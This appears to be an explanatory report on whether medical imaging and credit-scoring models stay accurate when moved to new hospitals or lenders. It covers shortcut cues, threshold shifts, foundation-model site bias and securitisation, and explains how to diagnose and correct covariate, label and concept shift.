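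DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays to find which cues the network used. In one test they swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The test used a single pair of images, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

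The team also tested other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy. The original networks also lost as much when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labels is unlikely to be the cause.

An external test does not always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could rely partly on sex and still pass the test. These models probably did little harm, though the extent is unclear. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

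More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### How often accuracy falls, and by how much

Both of these studies went looking for trouble. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, give a broader picture. They collected every study they could find from 2015 to early 2021 that tested a deep learning model for radiology on outside data, and compared the results with those on the developers' own data. The 83 studies covered 86 algorithms, nearly half of them for the chest. The counts below follow from the percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

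| Change in AUROC on outside data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Accuracy fell at least slightly for 81% of the algorithms, but the size of the drop varied. Just over half lost little accuracy or improved, while a quarter lost 0.10 or more on a scale of 0 to 1. Epic's first sepsis model also lost that much at Michigan.

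The outside datasets were usually smaller than the developers' own, so chance probably accounts for some of the gains and losses. Only three studies collected any of their data prospectively. Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the loss, so it is hard for a hospital to predict from a publication whether a model will stay accurate. Choosing a different network design may not help much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that no design was consistently robust in tests on four large public X-ray collections.

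*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen et al., 2025) reviewed studies of CT and MRI scans from 2022 to 2025 and found a median fall in AUROC of only about 0.03. That may reflect better models, but just six studies met the review's criteria. The size of the fall can also depend heavily on the measure. In one of the six studies, a model for detecting neck fractures had almost the same sensitivity on outside data, 86% against 85%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it raised false alarms about five times as often among patients without a fracture. The outside test included only 50 such patients, who were older than those in the training data.

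### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

A change of equipment can disrupt a model even at the same hospital. In British breast screening, two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial model from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screens from the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia ranked the screens well (AUROC 0.95), but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service.

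Kheiron used some of the Grampian data to set a higher threshold. The researchers then saw Mia's recall rate jump at four of the five mammography machines, on different dates that matched an upgrade to each machine's software. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% to 24–39%. The first human reader's rate hardly moved, so the upgrade had presumably altered the images in a way that made little difference to people.

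Setting a separate threshold for each software version lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. It would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening, compared with 261 for the first reader, who recalled 5.4% of the women. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers found between screening rounds.

This failure looks different from the COVID-19 one. Mia still ranked women with cancer above most women without it, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure that shift. Sharma and Ng (2023) conclude that AI has potential as one of the two readers across programmes, equipment and countries. The study's corresponding author worked at Kheiron. The Grampian results are compatible with that conclusion, provided someone checks the threshold at each site and after each upgrade.

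### Models pretrained on many hospitals

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general patterns from a huge collection of images. In pathology, the model converts a small patch of a microscope slide into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the patch. Developers then train a much smaller classifier on the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled slides. The foundation model's pretraining mostly uses no diagnostic labels, so it doesn't teach the model that the shade of a laboratory's stain matters less than the shape of a cell. The model may therefore not learn to disregard where a slide came from, even though its training images usually come from many hospitals.

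de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier working from the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. For UNI2-h, the figures were 96% and 75%.

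They also defined a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, up from its predecessor's 0.93. But Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than the original Phikon's 0.84.

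The hospital's signature also contributed to wrong answers. de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours in the embedding, and when the result was wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, one in five would have come from the patch's own hospital. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This method gives the signature a lot of influence, and a classifier that learns which parts of the embedding matter may be less affected.

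In the latest large test, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 models they evaluated. Their benchmark covers 28 tissue and disease classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69 reported in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the work.

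An embedding can reveal the hospital without harming diagnosis, if knowing the hospital doesn't help the classifier predict the diagnosis during training. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested when it does harm. They trained classifiers on whole slides from two centres at a time, for tasks such as separating benign from malignant skin tumours, and varied how closely the diagnosis followed the centre. They measured this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when both centres supply the same mix of diagnoses and 1 when each diagnosis comes from a different centre, as in the COVID-19 datasets. The test slides never had such a link.

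Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, across six foundation models and four datasets. Two models trained on images paired with text, CONCH and KEEP, still distinguished two types of breast cancer well when the link was strong. The links were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often real training data cause this harm. But strong links do occur; the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH give a V of about 0.49, near the middle of the scale.

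Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical method, to remove differences between centres from the embeddings. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 comparisons. Retraining part of the foundation model looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a small update using public images made models more robust and improved their performance on most diagnostic tasks.

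Evidence about pretrained radiology models is weaker, partly because public collections don't always record the hospital. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify an image's source from its embedding. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains its probes on 7,000 images per source, so guessing between two sources would be right half the time. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) uses a collection without verified hospital labels, so its probes could only predict which folder an image came from. The paper cautions that success at this does not prove that a model encodes the hospital.

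### Radiologists use context too

Lasko and colleagues object to treating the use of these cues as cheating. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist asks which part of the body a biopsy came from. If a model can infer such facts from an image, they see no reason it shouldn't use them. Their argument partly holds for Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, because pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, so recognising the ward could improve predictions at that hospital.

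A model moved to a new hospital keeps the associations it learned at the old one until someone retrains it, whereas a radiologist who changes hospitals can ask which machines each department uses. Suleman and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on chest X-ray models that can infer patients' race. In that work, models that relied less on such demographic cues tended to stay more accurate in new populations.

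Even at the original hospital, the radiologist may already know what the model has inferred, such as the patient's ward. If the model raises the score because of the ward and the radiologist then also adjusts for the ward, the same fact is counted twice. Similarly, DeGrave told the Allen School that a model's shortcut of inferring a patient's age is "not wrong per se", but that doctors expect the score to reflect signs of disease in the image.

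Some cues hold at almost every hospital but still make a model unreliable for new diagnoses. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays with that label also show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes the drain as a typical shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no drain yet.

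## Do credit models carry over from one lender to another?

A small lender may have too few past loans to fit its own model, and a lender with a new product has no past loans for that product. Both can use a score that someone else built on other lenders' customers. The score will work well only if the same facts about an applicant signal roughly the same risk at the new lender as at the original ones. Lenders affect this by choosing whom to approve and what to do when a customer struggles to pay.

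### How lenders build a score

Andreeva, Ansell and Crook (2008), in *Credit scoring in the context of European integration*, studied a retail card with customers in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Their working paper, *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, describes the method. They took accounts from applications made between November 1998 and December 1999 and followed them until November 2000. They labelled customers "bad" if they fell at least two months behind in that time, because too few had reached the more traditional threshold of three months.

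The researchers then gave each answer on the application form a number, its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (share of good accounts with this answer / share of bad accounts with this answer)

If tenants hold 30% of a lender's good accounts and 50% of its bad ones, renting has a weight of log(0.3/0.5), or about −0.5. A negative weight means a higher risk than average. Andreeva and colleagues used these weights to group applicants' answers with similar risks. They then used logistic regression, the method behind Epic's first sepsis model, to estimate the probability of repayment from these groups. The lender refuses applicants whose probability falls below a cutoff.

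A lender's own model can use anything the lender records, and it predicts default on the lender's own product. A general score uses the files of a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) describes the best-known American one, the FICO score, which summarises a person's credit history but leaves out income and assets. The score ranks people by their chance of a negative credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Mortgage lenders care about a longer period, and the paper cites 1993 research in which the score's ability to predict mortgage defaults fell by about 25% over three to five years.

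### Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid

A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, whereas a hospital can usually find out whether a patient with a low score went on to develop sepsis. In the three-country study, the card issuer refused roughly 37% to 45% of applicants, depending on the country, so the researchers could fit their models only to the rest.

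A credit model can mislead a second lender that screens applicants differently from the first. Suppose the first lender approves renters only if they have held the same job for five years. Those renters repay well, so a model fitted to that lender's records associates renting with low risk. A second lender that never asks renters about their jobs will approve riskier ones, and the model will underestimate how many default. The pneumonia model was misleading about asthma for a similar reason.

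Some developers state which borrowers their model is meant for. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes a car loan model built on customers with a FICO car loan score above 660, and advises lenders to use it only in that range. It also warns that the model's scores are not default probabilities, because the developers gave defaults extra weight in training. A lender could use the scores to rank applicants, but not to set an interest rate that covers expected losses.

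### Six card issuers, and each model tried at the other five

*Risk and risk management in the credit card industry* (Butaru, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used records from six large US banks for 2009 to 2013. A financial regulator had collected the records, and a contractor had linked them to credit bureau files. The team predicted which existing accounts would fall 90 days behind on payments within two, three or four quarters. Their 87 inputs covered the account, the customer's other debts and the local economy. They fitted separate models for each bank and tested them on that bank's later accounts.

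Accuracy, measured by the F-measure (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value), varied widely between banks. For decision trees predicting two quarters ahead, it averaged 63.8% at the worst bank and 81.6% at the best. But each model was tested at the bank that supplied its training data, so this gap doesn't measure how well models transfer. Some banks' customers may be harder to predict, and positive predictive value also depends on the delinquency rate, which ranged from 1.36% to 4.36% a year across the banks.

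Butaru and colleagues also ranked the inputs by their importance in each bank's trees. The number of days a payment was overdue came first or close to it at every bank, but the banks differed on the other inputs. Correlations between two banks' rankings ranged from 46.5% to 80.3%, whereas correlations between the rankings for different forecast periods were about 90% or more. The input recording whether the bank had frozen the customer's credit line had an average rank of 1.3 at Bank 4 and 48.7 at Bank 3. A freeze is the bank's decision, so what it indicates about a customer depends on the bank's policy, much as an antibiotic order in Epic's model depended on what a doctor already suspected.

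Noise could also explain the different rankings, because a decision tree with many overlapping inputs may split on different ones after a small change in the data. A reviewer of the paper raised this possibility and suggested running each bank's trees on the other five banks' accounts, which produced a true cross-site test.

The test measured money saved. A bank that spots a customer heading for default can cut the credit limit before the customer borrows more, but if it cuts a good customer's limit, it may lose the business. Butaru and colleagues calculated the net saving as a share of what a bank with perfect foresight would save. Under their assumptions about balances and profits, the formula reduces to:

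value added = (bad accounts caught − 0.45 × good accounts wrongly flagged) / all bad accounts

A model that catches 70 of 100 bad accounts and wrongly flags 40 good ones scores 52%. If it flags more than about 2.2 good accounts for each bad one it catches, the bank would do better to leave every credit limit unchanged. The table shows the two-quarter results.

| Bank whose accounts were scored | Its own model | Average of the other five banks' models | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
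|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 75.5% | 22.6% | 45.6% | −29.6% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 56.3% | 41.8% | 51.0% | 28.1% |
| 6 | 45.2% | 41.8% | 53.2% | 22.2% |

On average, a bank's own model captured 55% of the possible savings, while another bank's model captured 34%. Some models transferred much better than others. Bank 4's model did as well, on average, at the other five banks as it did at Bank 4. Bank 3's model scored 43.9% at Bank 1, but Bank 1's model would have lost money at Bank 3, so good transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee good transfer in the other.

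At Bank 6, three outside models beat the bank's own. This may be due more to the weakness of the bank's own model than to the strength of the outside ones, because Bank 6's trees performed badly in two of the six test periods. A logistic regression fitted to the same bank's accounts averaged 53.5%, slightly better than the best outside tree.

Transferred models could do much worse when predicting further ahead. At four quarters, Bank 2's model scored −1,540% at Bank 5, meaning it wrongly flagged more than 30 good accounts for every bad account at the bank. But Bank 5 was an unusually hard case, and even the models built there scored below zero that far ahead.

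It is unclear how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered, because value added depends on how many accounts a model flags, and the cross-bank results include no measure of ranking alone, such as AUROC. An outside model might have ranked customers well but flagged too many of them, as the Mia breast screening model did in Scotland. But the test probably understates how hard it is to match one lender's records to another's, because the regulator had collected the six banks' data for a common purpose.

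Butaru and colleagues conclude that no single model suits all six banks. Their evidence is weaker on this point because the cross-bank test compared models from individual banks and did not include a model trained on data from all six.

### General scores built from several lenders

Pooling might help, as it did for de Dombal's abdominal pain program. The closest equivalent in lending is *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992), which used models from ten credit unions in the southeastern United States. The researchers averaged the weights in five of the unions' models to make a general model, then compared it with the other five unions' own models on loans that those unions had held back for testing. In every case the general model performed "very close" to the local one.

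A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, tends to predict about equally well over a wide range of weights. This is called the flat-maximum effect. For example, an applicant with missed payments, heavy debts and a short job history will rank near the bottom whether missed payments count for half of the score or a third. Changing the weights reorders only the applicants with mixed records. If the effect holds for credit, a lender gains little from estimating the weights on its own customers.

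*Applicability of generic linear scoring models in the US credit-union environment* (1996) revisited the question because the first sample was old and lacked some credit bureau information. Using data from 1988 to 1991, it found even stronger support for general models. Andreeva and colleagues still list both papers among the studies that favour custom models. Both readings can be right if "very close" meant that general models performed slightly worse than custom ones.

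Desai, Overstreet and Crook (1996) compared general and custom models at three credit unions, using both neural networks and linear methods. The general models did worse than the custom ones, particularly at identifying bad loans. Even a neural network with separate modules, which might have adapted to each credit union, did not handle the differences between them.

The weakness on bad loans matters because overall accuracy can hide it. If 10% of loans go bad, a model that approves everyone is right 90% of the time but catches no bad loans. A general model could therefore classify as many loans correctly as a custom one and still cost the lender more.

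The three-country card study found only a small loss from using one model everywhere. Andreeva and colleagues fitted a general model to all three countries' customers and compared it with separate national models that used the same 16 inputs. When each country's cutoff matched its own rate of bad accounts, the national models correctly identified 62 more bad accounts than the general model, about 0.1% of the customers in the test. The general and national models made the same decision for 92% of Belgian applicants and 94% of German and Dutch ones.

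Andreeva (2006), in *European generic scoring models using survival analysis*, predicted when customers would default, as well as whether they would, for the same card. The national models were slightly more accurate than the generic ones, a difference Andreeva called "not dramatic". In Belgium and Germany, the risk of default peaked two months after customers opened an account, compared with five months in the Netherlands.

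Neither study shows how a model would perform in a country missing from its training data, since the general model was trained on customers from all three countries. The countries were also similar, and Andreeva and colleagues accept that adding Ireland and Italy might change the result. They cite an earlier pan-European score by Platts and Howe (1997) that predicted less well than national models.

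Adding local information improved accuracy more than fitting the weights locally. Each country recorded facts that the others did not, and national models that could use them were more accurate. The German model added 23 variables and the Dutch one 13, several of them from credit bureaus. A lender that adopts a general score may therefore lose little accuracy by accepting its weights, but more by ignoring what it knows about its own customers. It could use the general score as one input to a local model, as Butaru and colleagues did with the customer's credit score. The 1992 paper also suggested hybrid models with a general core.

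Small average differences can still matter to applicants. In Belgium, the applicants whom only the national model would accept had a median age of 25, compared with 29 for those whom only the general model would accept. Self-employed people and people living with their parents did better under the national model, while divorced people and tenants did better under the general one.

These studies support ranking applicants with a general score built from several similar lenders' data when the new lender has few records. They give much less support to using a single lender's model elsewhere. Flat maxima are a property of linear models, so the credit union results may not extend to the decision trees that Butaru and colleagues moved between banks. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ranking or classification, but a lender that sets prices or reserves also needs to know how many borrowers will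 default. A model's estimate of that number can be badly wrong when lenders change how they choose borrowers.

### What happened when lenders began selling their mortgages

In the early 2000s, American lenders increasingly securitised their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records), bundling them and selling claims on the repayments to investors. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues argue that securitisation made models of mortgage default fail because it changed what lenders bothered to find out about borrowers.

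Information about a loan is hard if an outsider can verify it and soft if not. Hard information includes the borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information includes a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job, or that an appraiser has inflated the price of the house.

In their theoretical model, hard information is free, but the lender must spend time and money to collect soft information. A lender that keeps its loans will collect soft information in doubtful cases, because it bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Investors can't check soft information, so the price they offer depends only on hard information and the interest rate. A lender that discovers a bad risk can still sell the loan at that price, so it has no reason to collect soft information. Investors expect this and pay less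 for all such loans, but that doesn't restore the lender's incentive.

Suppose 100 people with the same FICO score and loan-to-value ratio apply, and 20 of them would default if approved. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns away 15 of the 20. It makes 85 loans, of which 5 default, or about 6%. A model fitted to those loans predicts a 6% default risk for such borrowers. Later the lender starts selling its loans, stops interviewing and approves all 100. Now 20% default, although the applicants and the model's inputs are the same.

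Rajan and colleagues tested the argument on securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as expected if loan officers' private judgements had come to matter less. In the version published in 2015, they add that lenders came to base interest rates only on the variables they reported to investors, ignoring other information relevant to credit.

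The team then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. For loans made in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The table shows how many percentage points too low the predictions in the 2009 draft were for the last two years.

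| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted with every year up to the one before | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices clearly mattered too, but they explain only part of the error. The researchers gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known, and between 40% and 60% of the refitted model's error remained. Falling prices also can't explain the errors for 2001 to 2004, when prices kept rising through the two years after each loan.

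Other checks also fit the argument. The errors were larger for borrowers with low FICO scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little paperwork on income and assets. When the team used earlier low-paperwork loans to predict defaults in 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was less widespread, the average error was close to zero.

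The evidence for the cause is still indirect. Soft information can't be observed in the data, and Rajan and colleagues did not know how much each lender securitised, so they compared years instead of lenders. Lenders had sold even the early loans in the sample, so the explanation holds only if they screened those loans because they might have had to keep them.

The study doesn't test a move between lenders, because the whole market changed at once. The mechanism should still apply across lenders at a single date. If one bank interviews doubtful applicants and another relies on the score, a model from the first will probably underpredict defaults at the second, even if both record the same inputs and serve the same town. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan said that when incentives change, "the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes". A buyer comparing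 the two lenders' applicants couldn't detect this from the inputs.

More data from before the change would not have helped, and might have made the predictions worse. Refitting with newer loans removed only about 40% of the error, partly because lenders kept changing. Industry models also had to be updated. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

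### Why there is less public evidence than in medicine

The direct tests of transfer between lenders described here use loans and accounts from the 1980s to 2013. None is as recent or detailed as the 2026 comparison of Epic's second sepsis model at four named health systems.

Confidentiality makes it hard to test whether a credit model carries over from one lender to another. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses data from Nykredit, a Danish lender that employs one of the paper's authors, and states that the data cannot be shared. An outside team can't check the model on the same customers, and comparing two lenders would require permission from both. Lenders also compete on their ability to judge risk, so they probably have less to gain than a university hospital from publishing a model's failures.

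Butaru and colleagues got around the problem because a regulator had already gathered the records, but they could not publish anything that might identify a bank. They reported delinquency over time only relative to the bank with the lowest rate, and avoided separate models for different groups of borrowers partly because industry insiders might have recognised the banks from the results. They also declined to analyse the banks' business strategies, so readers can see that Bank 1's model would have lost money at Bank 3, but not what the two banks did differently.

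## Which differences in the data cause the loss, and which can be corrected?

The six-bank comparison showed that one bank's model could lose money at another, but it didn't show which differences between the banks caused the loss. A buyer needs to know this because each kind of difference requires a different correction, and some corrections require data the buyer doesn't have.

### Four ways in which the data can differ

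Here, X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. For a sepsis model, X might be a patient's age, temperature and blood test results, while Y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is at a site, and P(Y) describes how common the outcome is. P(Y given X) is the risk of the outcome for people with a particular combination of inputs. A trained model estimates P(Y given X) at the site that supplied its training data.

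| What differs | Hospital example | Bank example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X), the mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Patients are older, but those with the same age and test results have the same risk as elsewhere | More applicants are young renters, who repay as often as young renters elsewhere | Reweight the training records |
| P(Y), the outcome rate (label shift) | Sepsis is rarer, but septic patients have the same symptoms as elsewhere | Default is twice as common, but defaulters' applications look the same as elsewhere | Adjust the intercept |
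| P(Y given X), the risk for the same inputs (concept shift) | Pneumonia patients with asthma die more often because staff don't send them straight to intensive care | The lender doesn't interview applicants, so more of them default at every credit score | Recalibrate, add missing inputs or retrain |
| How staff record X or Y | Monitors give different readings for the same patient | One lender records income before tax and the other after tax | Remap the variables |

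*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives two reasons patients with the same recorded inputs may face different risks at two medical centres. The centres may treat them differently, or the patients may differ in something unrecorded, such as a genomic alteration.

Differences in recording are easy to mistake for the other kinds of difference. The example of the monitors comes from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), in which a hypothetical team tries to repair a sepsis model before anyone notices that the two hospitals use different equipment. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) defines a related problem, a change in what staff record about patients and when. The patients and their illnesses stay the same, but an analyst who sees only the records would find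 a change in both the distribution of the inputs, P(X), and their relationship to the outcome, P(Y given X).

### Adjusting for a different outcome rate

The simplest correction is for the outcome rate. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. By Bayes' rule:

log-odds of Y given X = log-odds of Y + log (P(X given Y = 1) / P(X given Y = 0))

If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do non-septic ones, the last term doesn't change, so the new hospital only has to add the difference between the two hospitals' log-odds of sepsis to every prediction. In a logistic regression, this means changing the intercept, the constant that the model adds to its weighted inputs.

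In the earlier example, the two hospitals have sepsis rates of 7% and 2%. The log-odds are −2.59 and −3.89, so the correction is about −1.3. A predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, which the correction lowers to −2.15, or a risk of about 10%. If a bank's default rate is 8% and the rate in the training data is 4%, the correction is +0.74, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 19%.

Correcting the intercept requires only the local outcome rate, but it can do harm if the rate differs for another reason. Suppose the second hospital has less sepsis because its patients are younger. A model that uses age already gives them lower risks, so lowering the intercept would count their youth twice. Lasko and colleagues argue that sites differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes, which determines the prevalence of the disease. A hospital can check by comparing the model's average predicted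 risk for its own patients with the observed rate. If both are 2%, the intercept needs no change.

A fixed alert threshold can fail when the outcome rate changes, but it may have been a poor choice from the start. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* (Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict deaths among intensive care patients. The models were trained on 1,324 stays from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals, and tested on 110 stays from MIMIC, a database from a single institution. They flagged any patient with a predicted risk above 50%.

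One of them, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, flagged none of the 110 stays, although the patient died in hospital in 33 of them. Its AUROC was 0.642, so its scores still ranked stays somewhat better than chance. The death rate was 8.8% in the training data and 30% in the test data. By the formula above, a predicted risk of about 18% should have been corrected to 50%, so the threshold was far too high for the uncorrected scores.

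But the random forest had caught only about 1% of deaths in the eICU data too, so the move was not the main problem. The test sample was also small and unusual, since the version of MIMIC the team used contains only patients who eventually died, though not always during that stay. The study is better evidence against using 50% as a default threshold for a rare outcome than against moving models between hospitals.

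### Reweighting the training records

When the mix of inputs differs, developers can refit the model so that the training records count in proportion to how common such cases are at the new site:

weight = share of the new site's cases with these inputs / share of the old site's cases with these inputs

If 20% of the old hospital's patients are over 65 and 60% of the new one's are, each record from a patient over 65 gets a weight of 3 and every other record gets 0.5. With many inputs, there are too many combinations to count, so developers train a classifier to tell the two sites' records apart and calculate the weights from its estimated odds that a record came from the new site.

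The method needs the new site's inputs but not its outcomes, so it would suit a lender that has applications for a new product but no repayment history. Ploddi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring version by Qian and colleagues, which uses the classifier to find the training records that most resemble the new applicants, then favours the model that performs best on those records.

Ploddi and colleagues point out that reweighting can't correct for a change in P(Y given X), because the old site's outcomes still reflect the old site's risks. When only P(X) has changed, the benefit depends on the model. In a simulation they cite, by Steingrimsson and colleagues, reweighting hardly helped models with the right mathematical form but greatly reduced the errors of models with the wrong one. If the new site has more old patients, for example, counting them more doesn't help a model that already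 estimates risk correctly for both old and young patients, but it makes a model too simple to fit both groups fit the old patients better.

Tests of reweighting on real records have given mixed results. Ploddi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues consistently improved the AUROC of sepsis models by weighting, but did not always improve their calibration. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used 52,237 stays at four Boston hospitals in the same health system to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The F-measure averaged 0.661 when models were tested at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 when they were tested at another. Reweighting substantially improved almost none of the results.

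One possible reason is that the two hospitals' fitted models link length of stay to readmission in opposite directions. Ten extra days in hospital went with about 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital and about 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Reweighting one hospital's patients cannot reverse the direction of an effect. Ren and colleagues suggest that the patients differed in ways the records didn't capture, such as the severity of their illness.

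The study is a weak test of reweighting, however, because most of the models predicted poorly even on patients from the hospital where they were trained. Massachusetts General was the only hospital where a model reached an AUROC above 0.6 on the hospital's own patients.

### Dividing a performance drop between P(X) and P(Y given X)

Before choosing a repair, a hospital can estimate how much of the loss comes from each kind of change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) provides a method that requires cases with known outcomes from both sites, but the new site needs only enough of them to evaluate a model, not to train one.

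The idea is to compare the two sites on the same mix of cases. If the model makes more errors at the new hospital among patients with the same inputs, P(Y given X) must have changed. The comparison works only for kinds of patients that both hospitals treat, so Cai and colleagues define a shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common at both sites:

shared share of x ∝ (old share × new share) / (old share + new share)

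Write R for the model's error rate among cases with given inputs, and E for an average over a mix of cases. The total change in error then splits into three parts:

E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + (E_shared[R_new] − E_shared[R_old]) + (E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new])

Suppose 80% of the old hospital's patients are under 65, and the model's error rate is 10% for them and 20% for older patients. At the new hospital, only 20% of patients are under 65. The error rate there is still 10% for younger patients, but it is 30% for older ones. The formula gives a shared mix of half younger and half older patients.

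| Mix of patients | Error rates | Overall error | Change, in percentage points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | Old hospital | 12% | | |
| Shared | Old hospital | 15% | +3 | P(X): more patients of a kind that was already hard to predict |
| Shared | New hospital | 20% | +5 | P(Y given X): more errors on the same kind of patient |
| New hospital | New hospital | 26% | +6 | P(X): more patients of a kind that was rare at the old hospital |

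Of the 14-point rise, 9 points come from the mix of patients and 5 from a change in risk among similar patients.

With real data, the analyst again trains a classifier to tell the two sites' records apart. If the samples are the same size, the analyst weights each record from the old site by the classifier's probability that it came from the new site, and each record from the new site by the probability that it came from the old one. Records that the classifier can't confidently assign to either site get substantial weight at both, and these make up the shared mix. The analyst then averages the model's errors at each site, with and without the weights, to get the four figures in the table.

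If the first part of the loss is large, reweighting the old records may work, because they contain enough relevant cases. If the second is large, the developers need new inputs or new outcome data. If the third is large, they should collect data on the kinds of people who rarely appear in the old site's records.

Cai and colleagues tested this advice on census data, predicting who had a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there but 61% in Maryland. The team had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states, so the method was correct to attribute much of the drop to P(Y given X). Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

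In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. It was right for 66% of the general population, and the method attributed most of the loss to people unlike those it was trained on. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, the first part of the loss was larger, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. They had created these problems themselves and knew the causes, so the tests don't show how often the method would find the right cause in hospital or bank records.

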